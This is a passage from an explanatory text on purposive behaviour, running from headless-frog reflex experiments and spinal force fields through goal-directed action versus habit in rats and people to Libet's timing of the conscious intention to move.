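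| Medulla and spinal cord | Breathe, turn over when laid on its back, push away pincers | Jump |
| Spinal cord | Wipe off acid and change feet | Breathe or turn over |

### A conscious spinal cord

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own. He took choosing a new means to an end as a sign of consciousness, and a frog without a brain had apparently done this. If he was right, cutting through an animal's spinal cord might divide one consciousness into two.

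The philosopher Rudolf Lotze soon replied that the movements seem purposive because they are complicated, and that the frog is only repeating what its nervous system learned before the brain was removed. But brainless frogs also cope with situations they can hardly have met before. If an experimenter lays a frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the other leg rises to the same odd position and wipes the acid off. A frog with only its spinal cord can do this too.

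This is good evidence against a stock of memorised movements, but it does not exclude training or inheritance. Someone who has learned to add can add two numbers she has never seen together. If the frog's spinal cord contains a rule relating the position of an irritant to the position of a foot, the rule will work for unfamiliar positions as well as familiar ones.

The change of feet may also have a simple explanation. George Henry Lewes, an English critic and physiologist who became Pflüger's chief ally in Britain, described a frog that had kept only its medulla and spinal cord. When someone lightly touched its eye, it closed the eyelid. After three or four touches it raised a foreleg to push the irritant away, and after more it turned its head. Each movement followed one that had failed, but the frog need not have registered the failure. Irritation might build up while the stimulus continues,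 and each movement might have a higher threshold than the one before. On this account, the acid on Pflüger's frog would keep irritating the skin until the other leg moved.

### Lewes's dilemma

Lewes at first named two signs of will, spontaneous action and the choice of means to an end. He dropped the first after accepting that frogs without hemispheres do nothing unprompted. He also argued that no sharp line separates spontaneous actions from reflexes. A dog wags its tail on seeing its master, and a dog with a severed spinal cord wags its tail when someone tickles its belly. Both are responding to a stimulus, though we call the first action spontaneous and the second a reflex.

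Lewes then challenged anyone who thought the frogs were machines to name an outward sign of will. He was confident that he could produce any such sign in a headless frog. His opponents would then have to accept that headless frogs have a will or admit that intact animals give no evidence of one.

Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and left its brain intact. When he irritated its front half, it crawled away on its forelegs and dragged its hind legs. When he irritated its rear, the hind legs tried to crawl while the forelegs lay still. Lewes argued that if the first movement showed that the hind legs had lost their will, the second showed the same of the forelegs, even though they were still connected to the brain. He concluded that each segment of the animal has its own centre of will.

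The dilemma works only if headless frogs can show every possible sign of will, and they can't. Frogs without hemispheres, for example, don't feed themselves, as the table shows. Lewes was right that a dog's greeting has a stimulus too, but an intact frog can go looking for food when nothing in particular has touched it. An opponent could therefore choose a more demanding sign of will than changing feet and reject both halves of the dilemma.

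In an 1874 lecture, T. H. Huxley agreed that headless frogs behave purposively, but concluded that purposive behaviour does not prove consciousness. He went on to propose that consciousness never causes behaviour in any animal, including people. He compared it to a steam whistle, which accompanies the work of a locomotive without affecting the engine. This view, called epiphenomenalism, goes much further than passive frame theory, which treats consciousness as passive but essential.

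The frog experiments show that some purposive behaviour can happen without a brain. They leave open what consciousness contributes in an animal that has a brain, so they are no reason to conclude that it contributes nothing.

Huxley also denied that the spinal cord is conscious. People lose consciousness after serious injury to the front of the brain, and he thought the same was probably true of other vertebrates. Lewes answered that destroying the medulla stops breathing, yet nobody calls the medulla the organ of breathing, because breathing also needs lungs and blood. He added that the spinal cord might have a separate consciousness that continues after the brain's has gone.

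Suppose a man with a severed spinal cord pulls his foot away when a doctor tickles it, and says he felt nothing. His report doesn't refute Lewes, because the man speaks with the part of his nervous system above the injury, and Lewes could say that the part below it felt the tickle. Huxley conceded that no logical argument could defeat this position, but he thought it unreasonable because nobody could ever produce evidence for it.

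### What experiment could settle

Klein distinguishes two disagreements in this history. The first was about which movements survive the loss of which parts of the brain, and repeated experiments soon resolved it. The second was about whether any behaviour is a sign of consciousness, and more experiments on frogs could not settle it. Anyone who takes flexible behaviour as a sign of consciousness will conclude that the headless frog is conscious. Rejecting every such sign makes it possible to deny this, but leaves just as little reason to think that consciousness controls an intact frog. James complained that arguments of this kind could "eat each other up to all eternity".

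In Klein's account, the dispute ended because mechanical explanations of behaviour led to more successful research. By 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon was telling students, in a laboratory manual that included Pflüger's experiment, that "purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements". He offered little argument for this beyond a brief return to Lotze's idea of earlier training. Klein thinks Cannon was stating a convention, not a discovery, and that such conventions are neither true nor false.

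Klein is persuasive about consciousness, but he may go too far in denying that the convention could be true or false. There could be a fact about whether the frog feels anything even if nobody can find it out. Cannon's sentence is reasonable if it only separates purpose from intention. The experiments did help with the separate question of whether purposive behaviour needs a controller in the brain, because Rutherford's frog had no brain and still tried another method when the first one failed.

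### How a spinal frog aims

Later physiologists mostly left consciousness aside and measured the wipe. For *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, Sergio and Ostry (1993) cut the spinal cords of bullfrogs at the first vertebra and stuck tiny pieces of acid-soaked blotting paper at eight places on their backs. To begin a wipe, the frog lifts a hind foot over its back and places it near the paper, taking between a quarter and half a second. The foot then usually draws back a little before sweeping outwards and carrying the paper off.

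The frog placed its foot further forward when the paper was further forward, but it did not adjust for how far the paper lay to the side. When the paper was further from the midline, a part of the foot nearer the ankle swept it away. The length of the foot made up for the missing sideways adjustment, so the frog removed the paper from every position. An onlooker who saw only that result would think the frog was aiming in both directions.

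A simple rule can produce much of the frog's success at wiping away an irritant. Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989), in *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, note that spinal frogs can wipe almost any part of the body or legs. To do so, the spinal cord has to combine information about where the irritant is on the skin with information about the body's position. For wipes to the back, they found that the further forward the irritant was, the further forward the frog placed its foot, in a roughly linear relationship. A circuit can follow such a rule by sending a stronger signal to certain muscles when the irritant is further forward.

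Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980, *Science*) put the irritant on a frog's foreleg. The hind leg's posture at the end of its aim depended on where the foreleg was. Irritating the same patch of skin therefore led to different movements, which a single fixed path from skin to muscle could not produce. However, signals from the foreleg's joints could adjust the aim much as signals from the skin do, so no part of the frog would need to consult a picture of its body.

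Researchers agree less on how many ways a spinal frog can reach the same spot. Some reported that it can put its foot in one place with its joints at various angles. Sergio and Ostry found little such variety, although individual frogs differed in whether they relied more on the knee or on the foot to reach further forward. Pflüger's frog could use either foot, but each leg may have had only a limited set of movements.

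### Adding one pull to another

*Control of mechanically stable movement by spinalized frogs* (Richardson, 2003) describes experiments that help explain what happens when the leg meets an obstacle. Physiologists electrically stimulated one spot in a frog's spinal cord while holding its ankle in various places, and measured the force that the leg produced in each. The forces all pointed towards the same position, as if a spring were pulling the leg there. This pattern is called a force field. Stimulating other spots produced only a small number of different fields, and when the physiologists stimulated two spots together, the resulting force was usually the sum of the forces from each spot.

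A simplified version with straight-line springs shows why this is useful. Let x be the position of the foot. One field pulls it towards p₁ with a force of k₁(p₁ − x), where k₁ is the strength of the spring, and another pulls it towards p₂ with a force of k₂(p₂ − x). If both are active, the foot comes to rest where the two forces cancel, at

x = (k₁p₁ + k₂p₂) / (k₁ + k₂).

Suppose the first field pulls the foot towards 0 centimetres with a strength of 2, and the second pulls it towards 6 centimetres with a strength of 1. The foot settles at 2 centimetres. If the strength of the second field rises to 4, the foot settles at 4 centimetres. The spinal cord can send the foot to many places by changing the strengths of a few fields, without working out the path or the angle of each joint.

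Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, found that spinal frogs can get round obstacles. When the wiping leg struck something, the impact activated another force field, which added its force to the fields already moving the leg. This correction was a pulse that always lasted about the same time, but its strength depended on how hard the leg had hit the obstacle and at what point in the wipe. *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses* describes a computer model of a frog's leg, driven by similar pulses, that reproduces both the forces and the movement of a real wipe.

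Adding forces together doesn't select between them. In some exceptions reported in the same review, one field replaced the other. The spinal cord may therefore also be able to choose between fields, as it presumably has to when only one leg can do the wiping, but nothing suggests that it makes all such choices in one place.

### Pushing the leg off course

Richardson tested how well a spinal frog corrects a disturbed movement. A small robot arm, fixed to the shin just above the ankle, pushed the leg sideways for 25 to 75 milliseconds during a wipe. The push usually moved the ankle several millimetres off its path. In eight frogs, the leg still ended up about where it would have gone without the push, though the end positions differed reliably in three of nine sessions.

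Richardson then cut the sensory nerves from the wiping leg in another eight frogs, so that no signal from it could reach the spinal cord. After a push, their legs still returned most of the way to their usual end point. However, the further the push had moved the leg, the further from that point it finished, and the size of the initial displacement accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the final one. Frogs with intact nerves showed no such relationship.

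If feedback corrected the movement, it should also have changed muscle activity after a push. Only eight of 132 statistical comparisons showed a difference, and chance alone would produce six or seven. But six of the eight came from the 30 comparisons for the two muscles most active early in the movement, where chance would produce only one or two. Feedback therefore made some of the correction, but the muscles' stiffness and damping (resistance to rapid movement) made most of it. Richardson and colleagues gave similar weight to stiffness and damping in a 2005 paper.

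This partly supports the case for passive mechanics, but the stiffness comes from muscles that the spinal cord has activated. The frogs also needed feedback for other parts of the task. In *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories* (2000), Kargo and Giszter studied 45 spinal frogs that wiped one hind leg with the other. After cutting the same sensory nerves, they found that the wiping leg set off in a different direction, followed a more curved path and overshot its target. The leg's mechanics seem able to bring it back towards a position, but the frog often seems to need signals from the leg to aim at the right one. People may depend on corrections even more. Richardson cites two studies in which a brief disturbance left people's arms short of the usual end point when they made no voluntary correction.

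### What counts as a reflex

Charles Sherrington, the British physiologist who made the reflex central to the study of the nervous system, defined it strictly as a response that is the same every time, grows with the strength of the stimulus and follows it after a definite delay. The frog's wipe hardly counts as a reflex under this definition, because stimulating the same area of skin can produce different movements. Some of the standard examples of reflexes don't meet the definition either.

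The knee jerk is one of the simplest reflexes in the human body. A tap below the kneecap stretches a muscle, and a signal passes to the spinal cord and back with only one connection between nerve cells on the main route. Even so, the jerk gets stronger if the person clenches her hands. Physiologists can produce a similar response in the calf by stimulating the nerve with electricity, and this response is largest when a person is sitting still, smaller when she walks and smallest when she runs.

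Intention can also affect how muscles respond to a pull. In 1956 Peter Hammond suddenly pulled on people's forearms after telling them either to resist or to let go. The instruction changed a muscle response that began about 50 milliseconds after the pull, too soon for an ordinary voluntary reaction, but had little effect on an earlier response at about 20 milliseconds. The later response may involve the cortex, so it doesn't show that the spinal cord can adapt to a task. Better evidence for that came in 2019, when Jeffrey Weiler, Paul Gribble and Andrew Pruszynski found that even the earliest response in the wrist muscles depended on whether it would help return the hand to its target.

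A cat's spinal cord can reverse a response without the brain. If something touches the top of a walking cat's paw while the leg is swinging forward, the cat lifts the paw higher, as if to clear an obstacle. If the same touch comes while the leg is supporting the cat's weight, the leg pushes down harder. Cats still do this after surgeons have cut the spinal cord off from the brain.

Varying the strength of a reflex has mechanical benefits. *Role and modulation of various spinal pathways for human upper limb control* reports a simulation of a human arm in which stronger stretch reflexes made movements smoother. Some also helped the arm withstand disturbances, but some greatly limited how far it could move. An arm with those reflexes always at full strength would be steady but would have trouble reaching a high shelf.

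At a conference in 1998, five physiologists who study movement tried to agree on what "reflex" and "voluntary" mean, but could not. One of the two broad camps held that a voluntary movement is one that the person is conscious of and could have held back. By this definition, most everyday movements fall between reflex and voluntary, because people make them with little attention and often can't say afterwards whether they could have stopped them. Even a deliberate reach has parts that don't meet the definition. Muscles in the back tighten before the arm moves, and a person can't normally suppress this without giving up the reach.

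The other camp treats all behaviour as interaction between the senses and the muscles, and calls the simpler kinds "reflex" and the more complex kinds "voluntary". On this view, the boundary will move as neuroscientists explain more behaviour. One advantage is that the distinction applies to frogs, which can't report what they are conscious of. But it can't show that a headless frog lacks a will, because calling a movement a reflex would only mean that somebody understood it fairly well. The first camp's test of whether the animal can hold back a movement is more informative about control, and researchers could try it by rewarding animals for keeping still.

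Chirimuuta's *Reflex Theory, Cautionary Tale* explains how the idea of a fixed reflex became so influential. In the early twentieth century, physiologists such as Jacques Loeb and Ivan Pavlov treated reflexes as basic units of behaviour that stay the same whatever larger pattern they belong to. This made animals look manageable, since a scientist could study each reflex separately and then combine them. Pavlov had to isolate his dogs in a special chamber, away from passing footsteps and even from the experimenter, to keep their responses regular.

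Critics such as the neurologist Kurt Goldstein argued that the simplicity of reflexes came from the experiments. Sherrington himself had found that the area of a dog's skin where he could trigger scratching changed from day to day. Reflex theorists could attribute any missing response to "inhibition", often without independent evidence of it. Chirimuuta thinks that the theory is easier to defend as a tool for predicting and producing behaviour than as a description of what behaviour is made of, but that it failed even as a tool.

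The history weakens both sides of the argument over the frogs. Hall called the wipe a reflex because he took reflexes to be mechanical. Pflüger thought a frog that changes feet must be doing something more, because he took mechanical responses to be fixed. But a mechanical response can vary, so the change of feet alone can't show which of them was right.

### Learning without a brain

The spinal cord can also change with experience. Rats and monkeys can learn over several weeks to strengthen or weaken the electrically triggered version of the stretch reflex if the size of the response determines whether they get a reward. The training changes the spinal cord, but the brain has to bring those changes about, because animals don't learn the task after damage to the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord.

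Some learning needs no brain. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge wired headless cockroaches in pairs. One received a shock whenever it let its leg drop below a certain level, and the other received a shock at the same moments, regardless of where its own leg was. Only the first cockroach came to keep its leg raised. In 2024 Simon Lavaud, Aya Takeoka and colleagues reported a similar experiment on mice whose spinal cords no longer connected to their brains. Within about ten minutes, the mice that could avoid the stimulation by lifting a leg were holding it up, and they still did so the next day.

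Both animals in a pair receive the same shocks, so pain or fatigue alone can't explain the difference between them. The difference depends on the connection between the leg's position and the shock. This goes beyond Pflüger's experiment, because the frog's wipe may be a built-in response, whereas the mouse's raised leg depends on what happened when the leg dropped. It is also a better example of flexible behaviour for Lewes than the frog that changed feet. But it doesn't show that the mouse lifts its leg in order to avoid a shock, since the shocks may simply have strengthened one posture.

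### How much purpose the spinal cord has

The spinal frog shows the basic marks of purposive behaviour. It can remove an irritant from many places on its body, use the other foot when one is missing and bring its leg back after a push. It has no brain, so purposive behaviour of this kind does not need the basal ganglia or a supervisor in the frontal lobes. The spinal cord shows no sign of an inner agent either. In a loose sense the frog has a goal, a clean skin, but that goal is built into its wiring, as the water level is built into a toilet tank.

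The brainless frog doesn't pass James's test of moving away from a goal in order to reach it. Its foot draws back just before the sweep in about 80 per cent of wipes, whether or not anything is in the way, so the movement looks like a regular part of the stroke rather than a detour. The frogs that did make detours, round the barrier and out of the jar, had kept more of their brains.

A spinal frog also does very little unless something prompts it. The acid on its skin keeps it wiping, so it doesn't have to hold a goal without a stimulus, unlike the woman who remembers at five o'clock that she needs milk. Nobody has shown that it can put off a wipe for an hour or decide that another task matters more. The mice with severed spinal cords come closer, since their posture outlasted the training by a day. But this was a habit, which can persist even when its result is no longer worth having.

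## Whether the behaviour tracks the value of its outcome

Suppose the woman's husband calls as she leaves work to say he has already bought milk. If she then walks straight home, her turn towards the shop would have depended on wanting milk. If she turns anyway, she may be acting out of habit. Psychologists use a similar test on rats, because a rat pressing a lever that delivers food looks purposeful whether or not it is pressing to get the food.

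Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an act goal-directed in this strict sense only if it depends on knowledge of what it brings about and the animal wants that result when it acts. A habit meets neither condition. The situation triggers it because the same act was rewarded there before.

Tracking the value of an outcome is a different standard from persistence and plasticity. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still walk round an obstacle to reach it and push it with either paw. The rat corrects its behaviour to get the lever pressed, even if the food is no longer worth having.

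### Spoiling the food

The test grew out of an old dispute between Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike thought that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, without the animal learning that the response produces the reward. Tolman thought that animals learn what leads to what. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that if a reward loses its value, Thorndike's theory predicts that a rat will keep pressing a lever for it, whereas Tolman's predicts that the rat will stop.

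In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats' lever pressing tracks the value of its outcome. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. A control group had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. All the rats could then press the lever again, but no pellets came. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control group.

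These rats had never pressed the lever and then eaten a pellet they disliked. They must have learned separately that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant, and then combined the two. Experimenters can also make an outcome more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, some for water and others for salty water. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned salty water pressed more than the others, although the lever no longer produced anything.

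The final test gives no food because a rat that tasted the spoiled pellets after pressing could learn from that to press less, which Thorndike's theory also allows. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats that had been made ill by their pellets pressed as much as control rats while no food came, but less than the controls once it did.

Wanting is more complicated than the test allows for. When Balleine and Dickinson paired sucrose with illness just once, rats reduced their lever pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. It seems that a rat has to taste the sucrose to discover that it no longer likes it.

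Balleine and colleagues then trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose. Half received the lithium immediately afterwards, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. During training, the two groups had performed the second action 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. In the test without sucrose, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again before the test reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

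Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The last action before the food depends partly on the direct attraction of expected food, much as a smell can draw an animal closer. The earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about the food's value by tasting it. If so, devaluation can weaken an action even if the rat was not using it as a means of getting the food. The earlier action is therefore a better test of whether behaviour is goal-directed.

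### Practice and brain damage

Adams reported in 1982 that rats which had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever stopped when the pellets lost their value, but rats which had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call this extra practice overtraining.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same effect in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. After the same early training, some mice had two days on a schedule that rewarded presses about every 30 seconds, and the others had seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink its fill of the flavour it had worked for, and before another test it had a different flavour. The mice with two days on the schedule pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while those with seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

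A second kind of test breaks the link between the act and the reward. The experimenter may deliver food just as often when the animal does nothing, so pressing gains it nothing. Manusky and colleagues instead made pressing delay the reward. A drink came every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. Overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks.

Damage to particular areas of a rat's brain can prevent either kind of control. The prelimbic and infralimbic areas are parts of the rat's prefrontal cortex, and the striatum is the input region of the basal ganglia. The table shows what rats do when their food loses its value, according to the studies Dolan and Dayan review.

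| Damaged area | After a little training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Press less | Keep pressing |
| Prelimbic cortex or inner (dorsomedial) striatum | Keep pressing | Keep pressing |
| Infralimbic cortex or outer (dorsolateral) striatum | Press less | Press less |

This pattern is strong evidence that goal-directed action and habit depend on partly separate circuits, because each can survive damage that removes the other. Both circuits include cortex and basal ganglia, so the division between goal-directed action and habit is not a division between those two regions.

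A habit also leaves the animal's knowledge of the outcome in place. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the outer striatum of overtrained mice, the mice became sensitive to the drink's value again. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that moving a rat to a different box or giving it unexpected rewards can have a similar effect. He concludes that a habit inhibits goal-direction without erasing it.

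Bouton's experiments also raise doubts about whether repetition alone makes habits. In some procedures, rats form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But when a lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and only about half the tones brought a reward, the rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards. Rats that earned a reward during every tone did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions once the reward becomes predictable.

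### Stored values and recomputed values

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained the two kinds of control using reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system can learn from reward. Suppose lever A produces food worth 10 to a rat, and lever B produces sugar worth 6. Each lever works with a probability of 0.8, so pressing A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and pressing B is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

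A model-free system stores only the value of each lever, 8 for A and 4.8 for B. A model-based system stores what each lever produces and how often, and calculates the values when it has to choose. Before A's food is spoiled, both systems prefer A. Afterwards that food is worth 0. The model-free system still has the old values, so it presses A. The model-based system calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 for A and 4.8 for B, so it presses B.

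The model-free system can change its stored values only through experience. After each press it compares the reward with the value it had stored, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + r × (reward − old value),

where r is the learning rate. If r is 0.2 and pressing A now brings a reward of 0, the value of A falls from 8 to 6.4, then to 5.12 and then to 4.1. After three presses the system prefers B.

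The same arithmetic shows why the rats get no food during the test. If they did, the value of A would fall in this way for a rat whose food had been spoiled but stay near 8 for a control rat, so the two would behave differently even if both were entirely model-free. Without food, the value falls equally for both, and any difference between them must come from knowledge of what the lever used to produce.

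Stored values are quick to use but need a lot of experience to become accurate. Recomputing makes better use of a little experience, but it takes effort, and errors build up with every step the system looks ahead. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates how uncertain each method is and relies on the more certain one. This would explain why rats begin as goal-directed and later form habits. It would also explain why rats that work for two different rewards on two levers tend to remain goal-directed, since they get less practice with each. A real rat in the example might therefore press B even after long training.

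As Drummond and Niv mention, a weighted average could replace the arbitrator that the theory seems to need for choosing between the methods. Suppose that early in training the recomputed value of A counts four times as much as the stored one. The combined value is (8 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 1.6, which is less than 4.8, so the rat presses B. If long training reverses the weights, the combined value is (4 × 8 + 0) / 5 = 6.4, and the rat presses A. Something still has to set the weights, but it only has to measure uncertainty and requires no information about levers or food.

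Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, model goal-directed action and habit with a single system. The model adds the rewards predicted for the next few steps to a stored estimate of all later reward. It learns the next few steps quickly, but the stored estimate takes many sessions to build up, so the estimate's influence grows with practice. In simulations of between 1 and 40 training sessions, spoiling the food had less effect as training increased, although the model never switched methods. The shift from goal-directed action to habit is therefore weak evidence for two rival systems, though the simulations don't show that rats work this way. The lesion studies are better evidence, but a single system could also have its forward search and its stored estimates in different parts of the brain.

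### The missing habits in people

If habits form by repetition, they should be easy to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, much like overtrained rats.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to find such an effect, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist in plain view. Extra practice did not make people more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that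 wrist.

These experiments may have been too short for habits to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which everyday habits took 66 days to form on average. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time to think. In some experiments, the same people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly and in a goal-directed way when they had longer.

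The newest studies have not found the effect either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) broke the link between the action and the reward instead of devaluing the reward. In the first of their three experiments, 50 students pressed keys for coins, with four times as much practice on one key as on another. The researchers then changed the rule so that a coin was more likely in a second when the students did nothing (probability 0.9) than when they pressed (0.6). Pressing fell from 90 to 38 per cent of the available seconds on the heavily practised key, and from 88 to 36 per cent on the other.

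Even people who keep pressing may not be acting out of habit. In Tricomi's task and later versions of it, a participant who has had enough of a snack might still want to earn some to eat later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The evaluation of devaluation* by using money and turning one of the rewards into a loss. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, and the longer training did not make students less sensitive to the change. The students who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. The correlation was only 0.32, so misunderstanding can't explain everything, but these results show that the test works only if the experimenter knows what the outcome is worth to the person.

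The human results also weaken the case for a link between habits and stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite studies that measured people's model-based and model-free learning in a separate task. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, as the theory predicts. But people's scores for model-free learning were unrelated to how habitual they were. Someone who keeps pressing after the outcome loses its value may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

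### Recomputing without a controller

In the example with two levers, a simple circuit can recompute values without an inner agent that considers the facts and decides. In a hypothetical circuit, activity for "press A" excites activity for "food" through a connection of strength 0.8, and "food" excites a value signal through a connection of strength 10. Activity that passes through both connections is multiplied by 8. Illness reduces the second connection to 0, so every action that leads to the food loses its value at once. The value signals for A and B can compete like accumulators. No part of the circuit has to understand that the food is bad or compare the levers from outside.

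The evidence from rats fits a circuit of interacting parts fairly well. Besides the prelimbic cortex and inner striatum, Daw and colleagues list the amygdala and a taste area of the cortex among the places where damage makes rats ignore a loss of value. The connections between areas also matter. In *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, experimenters damaged the prelimbic cortex on one side of the brain and a connected part of the thalamus on the other, and cut the fibres between the two sides. Each rat still had one working copy of each area, but the two could no longer work together normally. Devaluation affected pressing differently in these rats than in control rats.

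A computer model in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* connects several such loops, passing information about current value from a goal loop to later ones. It correctly predicts that damage to the prelimbic cortex or the inner striatum impairs the learning of an action, while damage to one part of the amygdala does not. This shows that connected loops could produce the behaviour without an inner agent, though a different arrangement might fit the same results.

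Dolan and Dayan report that rats ignore the value of their food if their prelimbic cortex is damaged before training, but rats that lose the area after learning to press a lever still stop when the food loses its value. The area therefore seems to help a rat learn what its action produces, and it can't be the only place that holds the goal while the rat acts. If it worked like the prefrontal bias signals in Miller and Cohen's theory, one would expect damage after training to matter too, although a rat pressing a lever needs such signals much less than a person resisting a habit does.

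Longer plans need more control. With two options at each step, there are eight possible sequences after three steps and 1,024 after ten, so something has to determine which ones the brain examines and when it stops. Baldassarre and Granato (2019), in *Representation Internal-Manipulation (RIM)*, distribute goal-directed behaviour across the cortex, the basal ganglia and areas concerned with motivation, but add an "internal manipulator" that selects and changes the brain's representations of goals and plans. They link consciousness to this process, which gives consciousness a more active role than it has in passive frame theory. But a simpler rule can sometimes replace the manipulator. Okitsu and Sakai's model always searches the same number of steps ahead, so it needs no mechanism for deciding when to stop.

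### Rats at a fork

A rat that reaches a fork in a maze may look down one path and then the other, several times, before it moves. Psychologists named this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to be trying out the paths in its head. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats that do it more are better learners, and rats do it less as they learn the maze, which fits a shift from searching to habit.

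Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, suggest what may happen during the pause. Each place cell in the hippocampus is normally most active when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate the rat's position from which cells are active. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when a rat paused at a choice point, the estimated position sometimes moved ahead of the rat, down one path and then the other. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported in 2009 that some reward-responsive cells in the lower part of the striatum also became active at choice points, before the rat reached any reward.

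These recordings are good evidence that a rat's brain can represent places and rewards that are not in front of it, an ability that a spinal frog doesn't need for wiping. They also suggest how several brain areas could divide this task, with the hippocampus representing a path and the striatum responding to what is at the end of it. But the path represented in the hippocampus might be a memory of an earlier run that doesn't influence the next one. To show that the rat is weighing its options, researchers would have to change what the cells represent during the pause and find that the rat's choice changes in the way they would predict from the new content.

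The pause may not be essential either. In 2020 Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues reported that place cells can alternate between representing two possible paths about eight times a second while a rat is running. Damage to the hippocampus abolishes the looking back and forth, but it also disrupts memory and navigation, so this doesn't show that the forward sweeps cause the looking. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures no longer noticed when their actions stopped controlling the reward, yet still adjusted their behaviour when the reward lost its value. A rat can therefore pass the devaluation test without an intact hippocampus, so at least in simple cases it can act for the sake of an outcome without first simulating the possible paths.

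## Whether the feeling of intending reports a cause

Unlike a rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food, the woman whose husband has already bought the milk can say whether she made a decision. She will say that she changed her mind when he called, and that this is why she walked straight home. An account of distributed control still has to explain why the change felt to her like a decision, though that feeling may be a poor guide to what caused her movements.

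### Timing the urge to move

Neuroscientists first tested the feeling of intending by timing it. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow electrical change, the readiness potential, builds up over the top of the head for a second or more before people move voluntarily. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people also become aware of intending to move that early.

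Their main results come from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand. After one full turn, each student flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it, trying not to plan the moment. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, which the researchers averaged over 40 movements at a time.

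On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When all 40 movements had felt spontaneous, the readiness potential typically began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle activity, or about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously.

To check the clock method, the experimenters gave the students faint pulses on the skin at unpredictable times. On average, the students reported the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. They also reported moving about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active, when they could hardly have felt any movement. Errors of this size are too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds. But nobody could check the time of the wish itself, because only the student had access to it.

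Libet and colleagues left consciousness a possible role in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before a movement, when a person might still veto it. The students did report some urges they had not acted on. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) found that brain activity before a signal predicted whether people would respond to it quickly or choose to hold back. The veto therefore seems to have earlier causes too, but a decision with earlier causes can still affect what a person does.

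Before any trial began, the students had also agreed to move. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the conscious intention to move the finger therefore came before the readiness potential, and only the exact moment was left open. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* gives the hypothetical example of a woman who is stopped on her way to a morning meeting and asked when she decided to put her left foot forward. She might well say she decided when she woke up and didn't call in sick. Libet's timings don't apply to a decision like that, or to one about milk made at breakfast.

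### A threshold and some noise

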